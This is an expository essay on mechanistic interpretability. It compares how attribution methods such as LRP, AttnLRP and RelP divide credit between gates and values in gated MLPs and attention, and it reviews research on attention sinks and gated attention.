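An attribution method has to divide the credit for a gated neuron's output between the gate and the value branch. If the method freezes the gate, the value branch gets all the credit. Researchers can test this choice by changing or removing components and measuring how well the scores predict the effects.

Researchers who accept the split between routing and content expect attribution scores computed with frozen routing to predict the effects of most edits. Those who focus on routing expect many of these predictions to fail. If the gate and value are a single object, attribution in gated MLPs should work better when the two branches share the credit than when the value branch gets all of it.

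### Three ways to credit a product

Most of the competing rules belong to *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes a model's output score back as credit, one layer at a time, to the input. The credit should add up to the same total at every layer, a requirement called *conservation*. In a linear layer, each input gets credit in proportion to what it added to the sum. There is no natural way to split credit for a product like this, because setting either factor to zero makes the whole product zero.

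The *signal-take-all rule* assigns all of a product's credit to the content factor, which is equivalent to freezing the routing factor. The *half rule* assigns half to each factor. *Gradient times input* multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input, with no special rule for products.

The bilinear neuron used earlier has gate weights $(1, 2)$ and value weights $(3, 0)$. At the input $(1, 1)$, its gate projection is $x_1 + 2x_2 = 3$, its value projection is $3x_1 = 3$, and its output is their product, 9.

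| Rule | Gate | Value | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total for inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Half | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Gradient times input | 9 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 18 |

Gradient times input assigns the full 9 to each factor, so it counts the product twice, as it did for the neuron that computes $x \cdot x$.

None of these sets of scores matches the effects of removing each input. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 9, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 6, so scores that add up to 9 can't match both. The output is $3x_1^2 + 6x_1x_2$, and its second term vanishes whichever input we remove. The half rule divides that term equally between the inputs. Signal-take-all gives it all to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$, even though removing $x_2$ lowers the output by two-thirds. Its scores also depend on which branch we call the gate. Swapping the labels doesn't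 change what a bilinear neuron computes, but it changes the scores to 3 and 6.

Double counting gets worse with depth. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that once the other nonlinear steps are frozen, gradient times input doubles the credit on a path each time the path passes through a gated MLP, so a path through five of them gets 32 times its share. They use the half rule, which halves the gradient at each product, to correct this. Freezing one of the factors also corrects it, so conservation alone doesn't determine which rule to use.

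The credit the half rule assigns also depends on how the analyst splits the SwiGLU product $\sigma(g) \cdot g \cdot v$, where $g$ and $v$ are the gate and value projections. If we split it into $\sigma(g)\,g$ and $v$, each branch gets half the credit. If we first split it into $\sigma(g)$ and $g\,v$, and then split $g\,v$, the gate branch gets three-quarters. Arora and colleagues freeze $\sigma(g)$ and share the credit between $g$ and $v$.

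### A rule derived for sigmoid gates

Signal-take-all was first a rule for LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running memory. An LSTM's gates are sigmoids, with values between 0 and 1. They multiply signals that have usually gone through tanh, a function with values between −1 and 1. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) justify the rule informally by saying that a gate's purpose is to control the flow of information, not to be information itself.

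They also give a derivation, which finds the nearest point where the product is zero and credits each factor according to how far its input has to move to get there. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the product can be zero only if the signal is. The gate's input therefore doesn't move and gets no credit. The score is inexact when the signal passes through tanh, because tanh is curved, but a linear signal gets credit for the whole product.

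This reasoning depends on the two functions. With two sigmoids the product is never zero, and Arras and colleagues (2019) say this pair suggests a different rule. The derivation extends to a single attention weight multiplied by a value vector, because softmax weights are always positive and the value vector is a linear function of its input. It doesn't extend to SwiGLU, because Swish is zero when its input is zero. Either projection can therefore bring the product to zero, and the nearest zero lies along whichever projection is smaller. If the gate projection were 0.5 and the value projection 3, the same derivation would give all the credit to the gate.

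The experiments fit this reasoning fairly well. Arras and colleagues took an LSTM that classifies the sentiment of film reviews and deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences, in the order each method ranked them. For sentences the LSTM had classified correctly, deleting the words that signal-take-all ranked highest lowered accuracy about as much as deleting those chosen by the best methods they tried. Deleting words chosen with the half rule lowered accuracy hardly more than deleting random ones.

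The result was the opposite for a Swish gate. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, studied Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Each of its blocks passes information along the sequence and multiplies the result by a Swish gate. The researchers scored attributions by removing parts of the input in order of relevance and measuring how the model's output changed. Higher scores are better. The half rule scored higher than freezing the gate, with 1.978 against 1.577 on film reviews and 4.715 against 3.592 on images.

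This is the most direct evidence here that freezing a Swish gate makes attributions worse. It comes from Mamba, though, whose gate multiplies information collected from many positions, whereas a gated MLP works on one position at a time. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024) also didn't try freezing the other factor, because that would have discarded the branch responsible for long-range information.

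### Frozen attention on subject-verb agreement

The first version of *LRP* for transformers holds the attention pattern constant. *AttnLRP* (2024) instead applies the half rule, which gives the attention weights half the credit for what a head moves. It then uses gradient times input to pass this credit back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences. In each sentence, the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, and at least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb. The researchers attributed the difference between the two verb forms' scores to the words of the sentence, then checked how highly each method ranked the subject, as identified by an automatic parser.

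The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a subject token always comes first and 0.5 if the highest-ranked subject token always comes second. ALTI-Logit, another method that freezes attention, credits each MLP as a unit and doesn't trace that credit any further back. The researchers did not adapt it to BERT.

| Model | LRP (attention frozen) | AttnLRP (credit shared) | ALTI-Logit | Gradient times input | Random scores |
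|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.637 | 0.705 | – | 0.316 | 0.149 |
| BERT large | 0.521 | 0.580 | – | 0.249 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.808 | 0.353 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.852 | 0.408 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.623 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.557 | 0.413 | 0.326 |

Freezing attention works better than sharing the credit on GPT-2, but worse on BERT and much worse on Llama. Arras and colleagues (2025) say they don't yet understand why, since most components of these architectures are similar.

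Attention may not explain the whole difference on Llama, because Llama also has gated MLPs, which GPT-2 and BERT don't. The paper explains its product rules using attention as the example and doesn't mention Llama's gates. If each method treats every product alike, LRP froze Llama's gates as well as its attention, and AttnLRP shared the credit in both places. If LRP had no rule for the gates, it may have counted their products twice. In either case, the methods would differ in how they handle the gates as well as attention, and the Mamba result suggests that freezing the gates would have hurt LRP.

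Gates probably aren't the full explanation either. AttnLRP also does better on BERT, which has no gates. ALTI-Logit doesn't have to divide credit inside an MLP, yet it is the best method on GPT-2 and well behind AttnLRP on Llama.

In the sample results for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both the subject and the special token that marks the beginning of the text. If that token often outranks the subject, it would pull the reciprocal rank towards 0.5, which might explain the reversal. Nobody has shown that it does, but rerunning the comparison with the token excluded from the ranking would be an easy check.

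The benchmark is also limited for every method because it rewards high scores on the word that should matter grammatically, whether or not the model relied on it. If the noun in between partly influenced the model, the benchmark would penalise an accurate attribution method.

### Predicting the effect of a patch

Activation patching is a better check on attribution because it measures what an edit does. It is also slow, since each component needs its own run of the model. *Attribution patching* estimates the effect for every component at once, using two ordinary runs and one gradient computation:

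$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is a component's activation and $L$ is the output measure, such as the difference between two next-token scores. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps this formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP.

The researchers tested RelP on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The model has to name the recipient. They built 100 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped and measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the results of real patching. Each table cell gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP.

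| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

The remarkable increase from 0.006 to 0.956 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large isn't evidence for freezing attention, because the experiments didn't use the rule the paper lists for freezing attention patterns. It isn't evidence for the half rule either, because GPT-2 has no gated MLPs. The researchers used that rule only for Qwen2 and Gemma2.

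In GPT-2, they froze the gate inside each neuron's activation function and the denominators that rescale the residual stream. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, which multiplies the pre-activation by a smooth gate between 0 and 1, much as Swish does. The result therefore supports freezing a gate, though in GELU the gate and the signal it multiplies have the same input. The paper doesn't report how much of the improvement came from freezing the gates and how much from freezing the denominators.

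A frozen gate can predict a patch's effect better than the true gradient, because the gradient is accurate only for tiny changes and a patch can be large. Swish has its lowest point at about −1.28, where its output is −0.28 and its slope is zero. If a patch moves the pre-activation from there to 0, the output rises by 0.28. The gradient predicts no change, while the frozen gate, which is 0.22, correctly predicts a rise of $0.22 \times 1.28 = 0.28$. If the patch moves the pre-activation to 2 instead, the output rises by 2.04. The frozen gate predicts only 0.71, which is far too low but still closer than the gradient's prediction of zero.

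RelP was weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where none of its correlations exceeded 0.63. Correlation also doesn't measure overall scale, so a method could overestimate every effect tenfold and still have a correlation of 1.

Attention has a version of the same problem. Suppose a head gives two positions scores of 6 and 0, so the first gets 99.8% of the attention. The softmax is then *saturated*, meaning that small changes in the scores hardly affect the weights. If an edit lowers the first score by 8, that position's weight falls to 12%, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 2 percentage points. Freezing the attention pattern avoids the misleading gradient, but it leaves out the change in attention entirely and so predicts no fall. *AtP\** (2024), a refinement of attribution patching by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, corrects the gradient's error by recomputing the softmax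 when a patch changes a query or key.

### Finding small circuits of neurons

Arora and colleagues went further than the RelP experiments by freezing attention patterns too. In each gated MLP, they froze the sigmoid inside Swish and split the credit equally between the two projections. They used this version of RelP to find circuits of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

The task was again to match a verb to its subject, this time in four kinds of short template sentences. For each kind, the researchers scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the highest-scoring neurons, called the circuit, on 40 new pairs. A circuit is *faithful* if the model still prefers the right verb as strongly as before when all neurons outside the circuit are set to their average activations. It is *complete* if the preference disappears when the circuit's own activations are replaced instead.

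About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. *Integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient over a series of steps between two inputs, generally needed more neurons to do as well, and it used ten gradient computations where RelP needs one. Arora and colleagues ran the tests on the original model with nothing frozen, so the scores reflect the real network's behaviour.

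They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 neurons with high scores, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups by apparent role. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of a single neuron that responds to state capitals switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. The scores therefore led them to neurons with understandable effects, although the group for the general idea of a state had no effect on the top answer.

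The circuits contain only MLP neurons. During the tests, every attention head kept working and could respond to the changed residual stream, so the 200 neurons are sufficient only in combination with all the attention heads. The experiment shows that freezing attention is a good way to find important neurons for this task, but it doesn't show that attention stayed the same when the researchers replaced the other neurons.

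The advantage over ordinary gradients also disappeared when Arora and colleagues scored whole attention heads and MLPs on a standard benchmark. RelP and a version of attribution patching that lets attention vary both averaged 0.08 over five tasks on the benchmark's measure of how far a circuit's behaviour departs from the full model's.

### Different rules for attention and gated MLPs

Researchers now often treat the two kinds of routing differently. Arora and colleagues freeze attention patterns but share credit in gated MLPs, and Li and Subramani (2026) adopted the same rules in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. *MambaLRP* does something similar in a model without attention. It freezes the input-dependent parameters that determine what the model keeps from earlier tokens, and applies the half rule to the gate that follows.

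There are reasonable grounds for this. The LSTM derivation extends to attention weights but not to Swish gates. Gate and value are also nearly interchangeable when both projections are positive, while an attention head's two circuits are not interchangeable in this way. Finally, a gate takes the same input vector as the value branch, so crediting the gate doesn't send credit to another position in the text. Crediting an attention weight sends some credit to the query, which often belongs to a different token than the content does.

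Researchers therefore tend to follow the first view for attention and the third for gated MLPs. The evidence for this combination is weaker than its popularity suggests. The Mamba experiment compared the two rules for a gate. The 2025 agreement study compared them for attention, and its results depended on the model. Neither tested all four combinations of frozen or shared credit in attention and gated MLPs. Testing all four on Llama would show how much of the gap between LRP and AttnLRP comes from the rule for attention and how much from the rule for gated MLPs.

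Li and Subramani's results also show how much the choice of method can matter. They looked for circuits with both RelP and a form of integrated gradients that lets attention respond, using five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For individual heads and MLPs, the two methods' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.36. The circuits the methods found for the same task had a Jaccard overlap (shared components divided by all components in either circuit) of 0.23. For circuits of neurons, the overlap was 0.16.

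They then removed each circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing a random set of the same size and type. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the extra loss averaged 56% of the original accuracy with integrated gradients, but only 11% with RelP. RelP may have missed some important components because it freezes attention, but the experiment can't isolate that effect, since the methods differ in several other ways and their circuits had different proportions of heads and MLPs.

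RelP was more useful for telling tasks apart when its circuits were made of neurons. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of 26.8 percentage points more than removing circuits found for other tasks. But the neurons varied greatly from one example to the next. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of neurons for each example and looked for those that appeared in at least half of a task's examples. These shared neurons made up a median of 4.5% of each example's circuit. So a set of neurons that works well on average for a task can still poorly describe what the model does on a particular input.

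### Testing whether routing stays fixed

An attribution method can predict the average effect of an edit even when the edit changes the routing. RelP averages its scores over pairs of prompts, so routing changes that raise the output on some prompts and lower it on others can cancel. A few components with large effects can also produce a high correlation even if the method is wrong about many components with smaller effects. If routing and content tend to change together, scores based on content alone may rank components correctly while missing much of each effect.

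We already know that attention can respond to an intervention, since other heads seemed to compensate in the "Aunt Sally" experiment.

An experimenter could test whether freezing attention patterns and gates is safe by making the same edit twice, once letting them respond as usual and once holding them at their values from before the edit. The difference between the two outputs is the part of the effect that depends on changed routing, including the cross term from the three-term formula. If this difference is small on nearly every prompt, freezing is safe for that kind of edit. Repeating the test with only the attention patterns held fixed, and again with only the gates, would show which of them matters.

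The prompts should include cases, such as the banana example, where the routing view predicts that freezing attention patterns will fail. In that example, Kamath and colleagues changed the model's answer by editing only the query input to certain heads. That edit would have no effect if the attention patterns were frozen.

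## Whether gates and attention patterns carry content of their own

Freezing a routing factor discards any information its changes would have carried. A gate with two states carries at most one bit per token, but thousands of them together can carry a lot. Lakshminarayanan and Singh showed this with image classifiers that received the image only through 0/1 gates. The gates in most current language models have more than two states. A SwiGLU gate sets the size and sign of what its neuron writes, and in some neurons it reads the same direction that the neuron writes.

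Attention weights have less freedom, since they can't reverse a sign and must sum to one. Because of the second constraint, trained heads often put much of their weight on a token that contributes almost nothing to their output.

### Size and sign in a SwiGLU gate

Take a SwiGLU neuron whose value projection is 1.5. The table compares its activation with what an on-off gate would give.

| Gate projection | Swish of the gate projection | SwiGLU activation | Activation with an on-off gate |
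|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.93 | 5.89 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 2.64 | 1.5 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.40 | 0 |
| −6 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0 |

The gate is open at inputs of both 2 and 4, but the neuron writes more than twice as much at 4. Raising the value projection from 1.5 to about 3.3 would have had the same effect, so the activation alone isn't enough to tell which projection changed. At an input of −1, the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. The gate acts like a switch that is off only when its input is far below zero.

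This follows from arithmetic alone, so it would hold even for random weights. A trained model might still use its gates mainly as switches, with the difference between values such as 2 and 4 having little effect on its output.

### Closing off the large gate values

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* tests whether models need the large gate values. It compares SwiGLU with MemGLU, a gated layer with the same weight matrices but a different gate function:

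$$\text{gate}(z) = c\,\tanh(z)\,\text{sech}(z)$$

This gate peaks at about $z = 0.88$ and then falls towards zero, so a very large gate projection closes the gate again. For negative $z$, the curve is the same with its sign reversed. The constant $c$ matches the gate's typical size to that of Swish at the start of training.

The researchers trained three pairs of language models with 9 million parameters and three pairs with 30 million. Each pair had one MemGLU model and one SwiGLU model, which started from the same weights and trained on the same text in the same order. On average, the MemGLU models' final loss was 0.111% lower than the SwiGLU models' at the smaller size and 0.122% higher at the larger.

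They then edited the trained SwiGLU models without retraining, changing only the gates whose projections exceeded 0.88. The losses before these edits were about 5.73 and 3.55.

| Edit to gates above the threshold | Loss increase, 9M | Loss increase, 30M |
|---|---|---|
| Hold at the threshold's value (0.62) | 0.032 | 0.122 |
| Fade smoothly towards zero | 0.093 | 0.303 |
| Set to zero | 0.403 | 0.960 |

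Setting the gates to zero shuts the most active pathways, which would hurt performance even if the gates were pure switches. Holding them at 0.62 is more informative because it leaves every gate open and removes only the differences between large values. The loss still rose at both sizes, so the trained models were using more than whether each gate was open or closed.

Some of that rise may occur because capping the gates also makes the neurons' outputs smaller on average, which could hurt performance even if no information is lost. Only 5% of the gate projections in the 30M models exceeded the threshold, but they accounted for 55% of the total squared size of the gate-value products. The study didn't test a cap followed by rescaling to restore the average size, which would separate the two effects.

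The edits show that a finished SwiGLU model depends on large gate values, and the paired training runs show that a model can learn to do without them. These results are compatible because the other weights come to rely on large gate values when they are available throughout training, whereas a model trained without them learns to use its neurons another way. In the 30M MemGLU models, about 4% of gate projections still lay beyond the peak, but they accounted for less than 9% of the squared size of the products.

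MemGLU's gate is graded on both sides of zero and reverses signs more freely than Swish does. For small inputs it is nearly linear, which makes the neuron nearly bilinear. MemGLU therefore does not show that a gate can be a mere switch. The result is also limited to very small models. Every edit did more harm in the 30M models than in the 9M models, which might mean that reliance on large gate values grows with scale, but the larger models had also trained on ten times as much text.

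### Gates just below zero

Swish can output negative values, but none below about −0.28. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether these values matter or are only a side effect of choosing a smooth function. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they selected the roughly 1% of neurons whose gate projections, collected over many tokens, had distributions furthest from a bell curve. They then set those neurons' negative gate projections to zero and left the positive ones unchanged. This edit would have no effect with ReLU gates, which already output zero for negative inputs.

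Editing 2% of neurons doubled perplexity, a measure of prediction error, in Llama and Mistral, and editing 5% doubled it in Qwen. Editing equally large random sets of neurons had far smaller effects.

A general loss of quality could explain poor results on almost any test, so Kong and colleagues built a control with the same perplexity. They made the same edit to the neurons with the most ordinary distributions, and had to edit between 20 and 50% of all neurons, depending on the model, to match the perplexity from editing 1% of the unusual ones. When the models were tested on whether they still preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, only the 1% edit caused large drops in accuracy. On eight benchmarks of reasoning and comprehension, however, the control did more harm to Llama, raising error rates by 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the 1% edit.

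Small negative gate values therefore affect the model's computation, and in a small group of neurons much of their effect concerns grammar. The edit removes both the average negative contribution and the differences among the negative values, so it can't separate their effects. Replacing each neuron's negative gate values with their average would show whether the differences matter.

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) recorded how often each combination of gate sign and value sign occurred for one neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B over 20 million tokens of text. The neuron's output vector raises the score of "again", while its gate and value weights both point away from it. In 67.7% of cases the gate projection was positive and the value projection negative, so the neuron lowered the score of "again". In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile"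 or "instead".

In 17.34% of cases both projections were negative. Their product was therefore positive, so the neuron raised the score of "again". An analyst who treated a negative gate as closed would have missed these cases. The strongest of them were the easiest to interpret, because they mostly occurred where "again" was a plausible next word, for example after "once".

### Neurons that write what their gate reads

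A gate can carry content through its size and sign. It can also read the same direction in the residual stream that the neuron then writes to, which makes the usual labels of routing and content fit badly. In a 2025 study, Gerstner and Schütze classified neurons by the angles between each neuron's gate weights, value weights and output vector. They counted two vectors as aligned if their cosine was above 0.5 and as opposed if it was below −0.5. Two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never come close to either limit.

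| | Gate weights along the output vector's line | Gate weights roughly perpendicular to it |
|---|---|---|
| Value weights aligned with output | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| Value weights opposed to output | depletion | conditional depletion |
| Value weights roughly perpendicular to output | proportional change | orthogonal output |

The table doesn't distinguish between aligned and opposed for the gate, because flipping the signs of the value weights and output vector together doesn't change what the neuron computes.

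Conditional enrichment fits the usual labels because the gate supplies a condition and the value branch supplies the content. Suppose the value branch reads a direction for the word "review" and the gate reads whether a verb should come next. If the gate is open, the neuron writes "review" back into the stream in proportion to how much was already there.

In a proportional change neuron, the roles are reversed. In one example, the gate reads "review" and the neuron writes "review", while the value branch reads whether a verb should come next and so sets the sign and amount of the output. Labeling the gate as routing and the value branch as content would get this neuron backwards. In a typical enrichment or depletion neuron, both branches read the direction that the neuron writes. One enrichment neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "review" when "review" is already present, and the "again" neuron is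 a depletion neuron.

The exceptions are rare, at least by this measure. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write along a direction that one of their branches reads, rising to 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons, so fewer than 5% of all neurons write along their gate's direction. The other 11 models showed similar trends. In all 12, the median cosine between value weights and output vector was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last few, where depletion and proportional change neurons make up a larger share.

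These frequencies support treating gate and value separately, but less strongly than they appear to, because perpendicular weights can still track the same concept. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) stands for "well", a neuron can check for "well" twice, once with each branch. Gerstner and Schütze call this *double checking* and found it in a neuron whose strongest response was to an "Oh," followed by "well". They classify it as a conditional enrichment neuron, but its gate doesn't supply a separate condition.

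Gerstner and Schütze suggest that double checking makes detection more precise. If both branches read the first coordinate, the neuron opens and has a strong positive activation whenever that coordinate is positive, which covers half the plane. If they read different coordinates, both must be positive, which covers a quarter. This may be why most gate and value weights are nearly perpendicular. The examples come from the last layers and were picked to be interpretable, so nobody knows how many conditional enrichment neurons work this way. The angles limit how often a gate's own direction ends up in the output, but not how often the gate and value branches respond to the same thing.

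### Large attention weights that move almost nothing

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so a head that matches closing brackets to opening ones must still attend to something in a text with no brackets. If it spread its attention over ordinary words, it would add a blend of irrelevant information to the residual stream.

Trained models often avoid this by having the head attend to one particular token, usually the first, whose value vector is close to zero. Such a token is called an *attention sink*. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved that a head can't have a strong sink and a negligible output unless the sink's value vector is short. If the head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on the sink, no value vector is longer than $V$, and the output is no longer than $\delta$, then the length of the sink's value vector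 satisfies

$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

Consider a case where the sink receives 95% of the attention, the other tokens' value vectors have length 1, and the output has length 0.05. The sink's value vector can then be no longer than about 0.11, because the other tokens have too little combined weight to cancel a larger one.

A large attention weight doesn't mean that a head moved much information. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of $A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, which is the attention weight multiplied by the length of the vector it scales. The paper applied this measure to BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads put very large weights on the special token that separates two passages,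 but that token contributed little by the new measure.

The attention weights and vector lengths for the separator token largely offset each other. Their rank correlation was −0.69, so when a head gave the token more attention, it tended to take a shorter vector from it. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT takes shorter vectors from common words than from rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. Reducing a word's influence seems like routing, but BERT did this to common words through the content factor, so an analyst who studied only the attention pattern would have missed it.

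### Testing what sinks do

A short value vector suggests that a token contributes little content, but the vector could still matter if later layers amplified it. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports a test that set the first token's value vector to zero in every head that gave that token more than 75% of its attention. The language models' benchmark results confirmed that the vector carried no useful information in those heads.

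Fesser and colleagues ran a larger set of tests on vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. They found two kinds of sink that look alike in the attention pattern. *No-op sinks* have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. *Broadcast sinks* have value vectors of ordinary length, so every position that attends to one receives a multiple of the same vector. In the DINOv2-G model, most no-op sinks were in the early and middle layers, and most broadcast sinks were in the deeper layers.

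For no-op sinks, setting the value vector to zero hardly changed the model's final representation of the image. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector changed the representation much more, and so did removing the attention to the sink. Removing that attention has an effect even though the sink contributes almost nothing, because the sink's weight keeps the other tokens' weights small. Suppose a sink has weight 0.9 and content 0, and another token has weight 0.1 and content 5. The head's output is 0.5. If we remove the sink and renormalise, the other token gets all the attention and the output becomes 5.

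Broadcast sinks gave the opposite result on the first test. Setting their value vectors to zero substantially changed the final representation. But swapping in the sink vector from a different image had much less effect than swapping in an ordinary vector. In the heads tested, most of a broadcast sink's output seems to be the same for every image. So even a sink with a long value vector may carry little information about the input, and neither the attention pattern nor the vector's length is enough to show whether it does.

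Which token receives attention can also have little to do with meaning. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's attention sink to the first token's position rather than its identity. An early MLP transforms a signal for the first position, and the key weights then pick it up. Giving the first token the second token's position signal nearly eliminated the sink. Zeroing the three most important parts of the key weights cut average attention to the first token to 65% of its normal level, while zeroing random parts had no effect.

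Another way to test the explanation is to give the head somewhere else to put unwanted attention. OpenAI's gpt-oss models do this by adding a term to the softmax denominator that belongs to no token:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score and $b$ is a number each head learns. The extra term acts as an empty slot with a value vector of zero, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained otherwise identical models with and without this slot.

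| Model | Attention on first token | Length of its value vector, relative to later tokens | Attention on empty slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, standard softmax | 6.0% | 0.42 | – |
| 124M, with empty slot | 0.5% | 0.99 | 31% |
| 350M, standard softmax | 11% | 0.36 | – |
| 350M, with empty slot | 0.7% | 1.01 | 53% |

With the slot available, the first token's value vector returned to ordinary length. This is strong evidence that standard models shrink it because they have no other way to make a head output almost nothing. The slot lowered the loss by only 0.005 nats at 124M parameters, so the sink seems to be a fairly good workaround.

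### An off switch for attention heads

In a standard attention head, the query can change where the head reads but does not directly control how much it writes. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that control by multiplying each head's output by a sigmoid gate, computed from the residual stream at the current position. When the gate is near zero, the head writes almost nothing, wherever it attends.

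They trained 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models on 400 billion tokens with several versions of the gate. Lower perplexity is better.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Average gate value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | – | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head, one number per output dimension | 4.8% | 0.116 | 5.761 |
| Separate for each head, one number in total | 7.3% | 0.172 | 5.792 |
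| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 0.271 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors, before averaging | 29.7% | 0.221 | 5.820 |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 0.335 | 5.917 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 0.653 | 5.900 |

The last row is the best control because its gate has the same inputs as the most successful one and differs only in that it can't close. With that gate, the sink stayed almost as strong as with no gate. Most of the sink also remained with a gate that has the same setting for every input, which can close but can't change from one token to the next. To replace the sink, a gate has to be able to shut off a particular head for a particular token.

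A gate's ability to close explains why the attention sink disappears, but only part of why perplexity improves. The gate that can't close still achieved nearly half of the best gate's improvement, and the shared gate achieved most of it while leaving 30% of attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the nonlinearity that a gate adds between the value and output matrices, which otherwise act as a single linear map.

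A gate on the value vectors is an awkward case for the terms "routing" and "content". It multiplies content, but Wang shows that it is equivalent to a change in routing followed by a change in volume. Let $g_j$ be the gate at position $j$. The gated weights $g_j A_{ij}$ no longer sum to one, so call their total $Z_i$ and divide each of them by it. This gives new attention weights $B_{ij}$ that do sum to one, and the head's output is

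$$Z_i \sum_j B_{ij}\, v_j$$

Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens whose gates are 0.2 and 0.8. The output is the same as if the head had attended to them with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and then halved the result. Because the output is the same under both descriptions, Wang classifies a gate by what determines it. A gate determined by the query can silence a head when no token is relevant, while one determined by the value vector can filter out content that looks like noise.

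The two functions have largely separate benefits. Adding a value gate to models that already had the empty slot lowered the loss by a further 0.004 nats at 10 million parameters and 0.009 at 350 million. If the gate were only another off switch, adding it should have made little difference.

Even a query-controlled gate on a head's output changes what the head writes as well as how much. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) studied a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters. They identified patterns of variation across the tokens of a text and measured how much of each pattern's variance remained after the gate, after standardising every output dimension. Patterns closely aligned with the sink kept 74% of their variance, while other patterns kept 94.5%. When they averaged the gate over dimensions, so that it could only scale each token's output as a whole,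 the figures were 95.7% and 99%. Most of the selective effect therefore came from treating output dimensions differently. Kim and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, a production model, uses this type of gate, so the problem also arises outside experiments.

Gating also doesn't remove every kind of attention sink. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with gated attention, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate channel for sharing information across the image reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53. An analyst therefore can't assume that a gated model has no sinks, or that any remaining ones can be safely ignored.

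### Competing weights and independent gates

MLPs don't need attention sinks, because each SwiGLU gate depends on its own projection of the input, and opening one doesn't change the others. If no neuron's output would be useful, all the gates in the layer can be close to zero at once.

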